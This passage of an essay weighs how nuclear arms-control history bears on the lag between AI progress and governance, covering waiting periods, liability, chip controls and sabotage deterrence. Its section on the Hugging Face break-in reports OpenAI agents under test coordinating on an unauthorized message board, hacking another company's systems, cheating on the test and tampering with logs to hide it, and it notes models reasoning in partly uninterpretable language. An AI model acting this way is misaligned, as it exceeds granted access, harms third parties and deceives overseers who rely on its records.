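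AI progress might also reach a plateau, as nuclear yields did after 1961. Suppose time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months for two years and then stopped. After a nine-year delay, rule-makers would face models with horizons about 100 times as long as today's, instead of billions of times as long. They could then write rules without worrying that the next model would make those rules obsolete. But if progress stopped at a dangerous level, the danger would remain. Progress might also continue in other ways. Nuclear weapons designers moved from bigger bombs to more accurate missiles, and AI companies could make models cheaper or run many more copies.

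### Whether institutions have become faster

The premise about growth compares AI with institutions, so it would fail if governments now moved much faster than they did in the 1940s. There are some signs that institutions can move quickly. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry.

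Two months is very fast, but neither step meets Liu's test for ending a governance lag. A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment, and other companies can ignore a recommendation. The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 also rested on voluntary promises, and it collapsed after almost three years.

### Preparing agreements and verification in advance

If the argument is sound, governments have good reason to do slow work before a crisis, such as drafting agreements, deciding what would bring them into force, and testing ways to check compliance. The 1963 test ban is encouraging because its negotiators could finish quickly once they took up an idea that governments had discussed for years.

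Preparation is especially valuable when a technology changes quickly. The atomic bomb hardly changed in the ten months before the Baruch Plan. At the rate METR estimates, AI time horizons would grow about sevenfold in ten months.

AI company employees have asked for this kind of preparation. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from July, warns that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support work with other countries on technical and institutional ways to control the speed of automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported 1,134 signatures at the letter's launch, and the total later reached 1,171. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

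The letter argues that society may need "the option to buy time", and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. It does not call for an immediate slowdown. John Schulman, a signatory and the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing the necessary mechanisms without waiting for the government.

A reasonable reply is that people may prepare for the wrong thing. Lilienthal's consultants did not expect anyone to achieve fusion soon, and Amodei admits that uncertainty about AI's effects made good policies hard to design earlier. A prepared text also cannot make governments want an agreement. American officials, for example, never presented Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge to Moscow. Preparation can shorten the technical part of a negotiation, but it does little about rivalry or unequal positions. Hatz cites Boudreaux and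 colleagues, who conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not consider a proposal fair if it preserves one country's lead.

These are reasons to prepare several options and include rival governments early, but not very good reasons to wait. Drafting and testing cost little compared with AI development, and methods for monitoring computers could be useful under many agreements.

### Why safety work cannot wait until the end

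The same problem arises inside AI companies. Some people have proposed leaving much AI safety work until powerful AI is nearly ready, when researchers will know more about the systems they need to control. A company ahead of its rivals could then use its lead to make the technology safe.

According to Hatz's summary, Ord rejects this plan because of what happened with the atomic bomb. Ord expects the main ideas of an AI project would leak about as quickly as the American and British ones did, even if its security were as strong as that of Los Alamos. Rival teams would stay close behind, and the leader would have very little time for safety work.

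AI companies may have even less time than the Manhattan Project's history suggests. The United States had a four-year lead over the Soviet Union despite extensive Soviet spying. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American AI companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". A company that left all its safety work until the end would have to finish within those months or let a competitor overtake it.

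Late work has advantages, because researchers can test the actual system and more capable AI may help them find its faults. But they need methods and trained staff ready by then. Ord's objection requires only that they avoid depending on a long pause that rivals may not allow, not that they solve every problem in advance.

### Amodei's waiting period

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law that would create such a pause. He recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. He also called for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and measures to control the overall pace of advanced AI. He opposed stopping development altogether, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

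The wait is supposed to interrupt recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one. It would have more effect as development became faster. Suppose a company takes 180 days to build a model and cannot start the next one until the wait is over. A 90-day wait would lengthen each cycle by half. If AI help cut the building time to 30 days, the company could produce twelve models a year without the wait but only three with it. In practice the effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models during the wait.

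Sixty to ninety days is a little longer than Lilienthal's consultants needed to write their plan in 1946. It is long enough to examine a model and perhaps to decide on safeguards, but not to pass most laws or negotiate a treaty. Regulators would also have to decide which models count as much stronger, which could be difficult because estimates of individual models' time horizons are so uncertain.

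Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for its own models, which The Straits Times sees as a sign of pressure to keep up with competitors. Under the same assumptions, a company that built models in 30 days could still produce eight a year with that wait. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. Amodei says the company has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems. He wants a law because these steps slowed Anthropic but left its rivals free to continue.

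### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to serve their own interests, for example by supporting rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, applied the term to Amodei's plan, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes an Axios report. Sacks had already told CBS News that fear of AI "is becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making AI safe.

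Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, supports regulation but distrusts Amodei for a similar reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and points out that Anthropic was winning that competition as it prepared to sell shares to the public. A slowdown might protect its lead. Karpf doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

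Their suspicion is a good reason to examine the details, although Amodei's motives do not affect how quickly AI is improving. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and a company that helps write the standards can choose ones it already meets. The waiting period is less obviously self-serving, because it applies only to companies with the strongest models and gives their competitors time to catch up. A law could also exempt smaller developers and have independent officials make the decisions.

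In September, Sacks said that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down by themselves, and that product liability should discipline AI companies instead of a system of government approval (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability law has an advantage when governance lags behind technology, because courts can apply existing rules to new products. This gives companies a reason to be careful before legislators understand the latest model.

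But liability works mainly by making companies pay after someone has suffered harm, so in a catastrophe even a court that acted immediately would be too late. Liability suits faulty products better than catastrophes that would cost more than the company is worth, or in which nobody could prove which model was responsible.

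## Where the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI fails

The argument from precedent holds only if no difference between nuclear weapons and AI makes up for AI's speed. Some of the many differences would help governments limit AI sooner, but others would slow governments down.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that the comparison misleads policymakers and that nuclear institutions are a poor model for AI, for three reasons. AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear technology matters to world politics mainly because of weapons. Building a bomb takes plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can keep from one another, but AI has no equivalent ingredient. And even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI depends on how well it works. If they are right,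 all three differences also seem likely to make AI harder to limit, which is a reason to expect a longer governance lag.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI | Likely effect on the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies | Longer |
| Civilian value | Mainly electricity and medicine | Possible uses in every industry | Longer |
| Copying | Limited by scarce material | Anyone with a model's file can copy it | Longer |
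| Agreement on the danger | Wide after Hiroshima | Experts and governments disagree | Longer |
| Value of further progress | Fell once arsenals were large | No visible plateau | Longer |
| Public knowledge | Secret until first use | Public use from early on | Shorter |
| Arrival | First test three weeks before first use | Repeated releases of better models | Shorter |
| Existing institutions | No nuclear regulators | Courts, regulators and standards bodies | Shorter |
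| Supply of key equipment | A few governments built their own plants | A few companies make advanced chips | Shorter |
| Developers' attitude | Scientists wanted control but did not own the bombs | Heads of leading companies ask for rules | Shorter |
| Effect on its own development | None | AI helps to build AI and might help to govern it | Uncertain |

### Differences likely to lengthen the lag

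Governments built the first nuclear weapons, so a national leader could stop the work with an order. Companies build most advanced AI. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) counts 51 notable AI models from companies in 2023 and only two from governments. A government that wants to limit these companies must persuade them or pass a law, and they can lobby against the law while legislators write it. But regulating companies is easier in one respect, because the government is restricting someone else, while Truman and Stalin would have had to restrict their own weapons programs.

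A ceiling on warheads cost civilian industry very little, but hospitals, banks and software companies, as well as the armed forces, could oppose a limit on AI development. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes this kind of conflict in the history of encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software to protect national security, at some cost to American companies, and the software spread anyway. Governments do heavily regulate other valuable technologies, such as aircraft and medicines, but those rules mostly govern how companies sell a product. Slowing down AI as a whole would be much more expensive.

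Limiting only the dangerous uses of AI is also difficult. Klyman and Piliero point out that a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve poison. They exaggerate the contrast with nuclear work by drawing a hard line between its peaceful and military uses. Lilienthal's consultants rejected a system based on inspections in 1946 because power stations and bombs needed nearly the same plants. Still, a nuclear inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, while no comparable measurement separates a helpful AI model from a harmful one.

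Late rules are less useful for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI models can be copied. Once a company publishes a model, anyone can keep a copy, and Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove its safety restrictions with a little extra training. A law passed a year later cannot recall those copies. Soviet spies stole secrets of the bomb too, but the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium. The nearest equivalent to plutonium for AI is the large amount of computing power needed to train the newest models, but running an older model takes far less.

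People also disagree about how dangerous AI is. According to Vermeer, planners could describe a nuclear war in detail, but scenarios of AI catastrophe are less rigorous, and the public may never fear AI as it came to fear the bomb. Vermeer compares two attempts to pause research. In the 1970s, biologists worried that altered microbes might spread cancer. They stopped certain genetic experiments, and laboratories everywhere observed the pause until a 1975 conference agreed on safety rules. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, but the industry, including many signatories, ignored it. The biologists were a small community who agreed about a narrow technical risk.

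Agreement that nuclear weapons were dangerous was not enough to limit them quickly, since the first test ban came eighteen years after Hiroshima. Disagreement about the danger of AI probably delays serious proposals more than it delays a treaty between rivals who already want one.

The lack of a plateau could matter more for treaties. Once each superpower could destroy the other, additional warheads added little, so a ceiling was easier to accept. Hatz describes Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of the bomb. If every improvement in AI brings a further advantage, rivals have no obvious level at which they would be content to stop.

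The nuclear plateau was much easier to see in hindsight, though. The world's arsenals kept growing until 1986, long after both superpowers had more than enough warheads to destroy each other. The value of a bomb was also less all-or-nothing than Horowitz and Kahn suggest, since the handful of American bombs in 1946 gave the United States little usable power. Their description is more accurate for a small country that wants to deter an invasion.

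### Differences likely to shorten the lag

Secrecy kept Congress from debating the atomic bomb before Hiroshima. By contrast, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had 100 million users within months of its release in 2022, so voters and legislators could try the technology themselves. Outsiders can also study it. But companies test and use models internally before the public sees them. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents involving AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) may never become public (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

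Because companies release AI in steps, officials get repeated chances to intervene. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Nobody had such a routine opportunity with the atomic bomb. However, some dangers arise before a check at release can catch them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was still testing them.

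Courts can apply existing law to that incident without waiting for Congress. In September the legal group LASST sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking a judge to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If LASST wins, a court will have made a binding rule faster than most legislatures do. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that negligence and product-liability law might also apply. But he expected the courts to produce confusing results, and noted that criminal laws usually require proof that a person intended the harm.

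Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have asked for international oversight of AI, and both have pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example. Many of the scientists who built the bomb also wanted international control, but they had no power to grant it, while a chief executive can change how a company works. But asking for rules in general is easier than accepting a particular one, and companies can favor rules that suit them. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, said Altman declined an invitation to testify.

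### AI that helps to build or govern AI

AI could help to design its successors, which nuclear weapons could not do. At the hearing, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described a future with "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, said that leading laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. If that happens, AI could improve much more during a delay of the same length. This faster progress would increase the capability lag, but it might shorten the calendar lag if it frightened governments into acting.

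AI could also make governing faster, especially by helping with verification. Drafting is rarely the slow part of arms control; the 1963 talks in Moscow, for example, took ten days. Verification was a more lasting obstacle, so an AI system that could check compliance without revealing secrets might make new kinds of agreement possible.

Both sides would have to trust that system, and people are already losing the ability to follow how some models reason. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how soon AI systems would communicate in ways humans could not clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason in a mixture of English and something they could not fully understand. Hobbhahn said that training another model to translate would be a "very brittle solution".

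### The Hugging Face break-in as a warning event

A warning event is an incident that shows people a danger in time to prevent something worse. Proposals quickly followed Hiroshima and the Bravo test, but agreements took much longer. The Cuban missile crisis is the most encouraging case because the hotline and the test ban followed within ten months, though governments had by then been discussing a test ban for almost nine years.

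The facts of the July 2026 break-in are unusually clear for an AI incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents for a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 joined the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. Hobbhahn called recent incidents of this kind "our warning shots".

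Politicians responded within days of the news. By 23 July the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*). The same day, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Hawley opened a Senate investigation in September (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*).

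Legislation then stalled. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus in mid-September and that Trump still opposed regulation. Eleven AI bills had passed committees over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026), Everett and Gold called the window for action before the November elections "essentially shut".

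The administration instead chose an agreement with the industry. On 29 September, Trump issued an executive order and announced an accord with six companies. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them. The accord covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but set no deadlines. In early December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

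Three much stronger bills were before Congress by then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The strictest, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast companies improve their models. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which closely fits the Hugging Face case. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November 2026, they would grow 32-fold in that time.

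It is hard to say how much of this activity the break-in caused. Trump's order on assessing models before release came a month earlier. Several senators were negotiating a safety bill in September largely because a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, according to sources that LaCasse cites in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The break-in probably helped to turn general concern into specific bills, but it has not yet produced a law.

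The argument about China continued after the break-in. Senator Joni Ernst told the hearing that China would not pause if the United States did, and Senator Gary Peters had similar worries. Gallego doubted that a government that controls its internet so tightly would let AI agents operate unchecked. In 1946, the American bomb threatened the Soviet Union far more than the United States, but an AI system that escapes its developers' control could first harm the country that built it. Nuclear rivals cooperated most easily on dangers they shared, such as accidental war and the spread of weapons to other countries. Washington and Beijing could have a similar reason to cooperate if both governments believe the danger is real.

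### An atomic energy agency for AI

Many proposals would create an international AI agency modeled on the IAEA, whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material does not go into bombs. Vermeer thinks such an agency could suit AI if the risks were grave and widely accepted, and if advanced AI required large resources and physical equipment that inspectors could monitor. The agency would also need to assure other countries that they could share AI's benefits without building their own research programs.

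Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe consider nuclear-style inspections unworkable for AI. Their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look the same and are spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. To check how a country is using an AI model, an inspector might need to see the model's code, its training data and the systems that run it. This would expose commercial secrets and perhaps weaknesses in the country's defenses.

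This objection is strong against an agency that tries to police every use of AI, but weaker against one that counts chips in large data centers or checks whether a company is training a new model. Hatz cites a study by Baker that compares AI verification with nuclear verification. Baker thinks the difficulties could shrink to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, but only with a focus on hardware and early work on the technical methods.

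Vaynman and Volpe propose a different solution, a "cartel" of leading countries and companies that would keep military AI distinct from civilian AI. Members might put hidden identifying marks in military systems or run them on separate hardware. This could make later arms control easier, but it would do little about dangers from civilian systems. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a private company and were being tested at the time.

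An agency for AI would also take time to build, as the IAEA did. Governments could move faster this time because they can study the IAEA's mistakes, but they would still have to agree on what inspectors may see.

### Chips treated like uranium

Controlling the equipment might be more practical than inspecting the software. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips, and very few companies can make them. Horowitz and Kahn describe a supply chain in which Nvidia dominates the design of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Governments that controlled these companies' sales could decide who builds large AI systems, much as exporters of nuclear material try to decide who can enrich uranium.

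Hatz notes that supporters of the idea, such as Sastry and colleagues, recognize where the comparison with uranium fails. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect. Once someone publishes a trained model, others can use it without repeating the training, and nuclear technology has no equivalent.

Chip controls also weaken as software improves. A bomb-maker needs several kilograms of plutonium however clever the design, because a chain reaction requires a minimum amount of material. AI researchers, however, keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. If the computing needed to train a model with a given ability halved every year, then three years from now a group could train that model with an eighth of the chips needed today. Regulators would have to keep tightening their limits on chips, and would soon be restricting equipment that ordinary businesses use.

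Chip smuggling is already a problem. Horowitz and Kahn cite 2025 reports that Nvidia chips were reaching China in large numbers despite American export controls. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of chips to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known of any diversion.

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls give a country time before competitors catch up, and that what matters most is how it uses that time. That makes the controls more useful against a governance lag than their criticism suggests, since slow institutions need time. But controls that hold back only one side also preserve unequal positions, which made rivals refuse agreements throughout the nuclear period. China would have a better reason to accept limits on chips if they also applied to American data centers.

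### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They took the idea from mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. In the AI version, each country could sabotage the other's most important AI projects, for example by attacking data centers. Each would have less reason to seek dominance through vastly superior AI, because it would expect its rival to disable the project first.

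The strategy does not need inspectors or a treaty, so it could work while formal governance lags, but it requires both countries to remain vulnerable. Nuclear vulnerability comes largely from physics, because a few warheads can do enormous damage and missiles are hard to stop. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observes that American AI infrastructure is large, varied and mostly privately owned. Deliberately keeping it exposed would be difficult technically and politically. Mueller recommends protecting it, which would weaken the mutual threat.

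A country can usually tell who fired missiles at it, but it may not know who caused a computer failure. Mueller points out that a government expecting to remain anonymous is hard to deter with threats of retaliation. Attacks small enough to hide may also do too little damage to stop a major project.

Sabotage also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A nuclear power threatens to respond after an attack, but a country relying on sabotage would have to strike before its rival finished building an AI system, so its leaders would be acting on a forecast. The American forecasts behind the "missile gap" were badly wrong, but American strategy did not depend on bombing Soviet factories before they could build the missiles. A mistaken forecast of AI dominance could start a conflict over a project that would have failed anyway.

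Supporters could reply that rivals will consider sabotage whether or not anyone names it, and that clear warnings are safer than surprise attacks. This argument supports talks between Washington and Beijing about what each would regard as intolerable more than it supports relying on sabotage for safety, especially as the threat of sabotage would do nothing to prevent accidents inside AI companies.

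### Whether the analogy is still useful

Horowitz and Kahn would prefer that governments work through institutions that already manage widely available technologies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, the UN's civil aviation and telecommunications agencies, and the Law of the Sea treaty. They worry that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes effort away from more practical standards. Klyman and Piliero also suggest adapting a non-nuclear agreement, the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which limits how warships behave near each other without limiting the ships themselves. A similar agreement for AI could require countries to notify each other of dangerous incidents or the start of very large training runs, and it would not go out of date with each new model.

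Hatz answers critics of the nuclear comparison by drawing on a review of 43 works. Hatz finds that researchers use the analogy in ways that do not require close similarity, whereas most critics assume that people use it to find policies they can copy. Some researchers borrow concepts from it. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined the theory of arms races with that of patent races and found that spending on safety can sometimes increase risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Researchers also draw warnings from the analogy, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. It also makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered putting all dangerous atomic work under an international authority, an idea that Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived for new technologies.

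By this standard, Horowitz and Kahn's article is a good use of the analogy. They work out what would fail for AI by studying why export controls on nuclear material succeeded. But Hatz's answer does not fully address their concern about wasted effort. The review included only works that drew lessons from a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so nearly all were by people who already found the comparison useful. Such a sample can show what the analogy is good for, but not how often it misleads policymakers.

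The uses that Hatz defends also require less similarity between AI and the bomb than the argument from precedent does. A failed plan from 1946 can suggest ideas or warn of mistakes even if AI differs from the bomb in almost every way. Using the nuclear case to predict how long AI governance will take requires the causes of delay to be the same in both cases. Rivalry and unequal positions plausibly cause delay in both, but the private ownership, copying and economic value of AI had no close equivalent in 1945.
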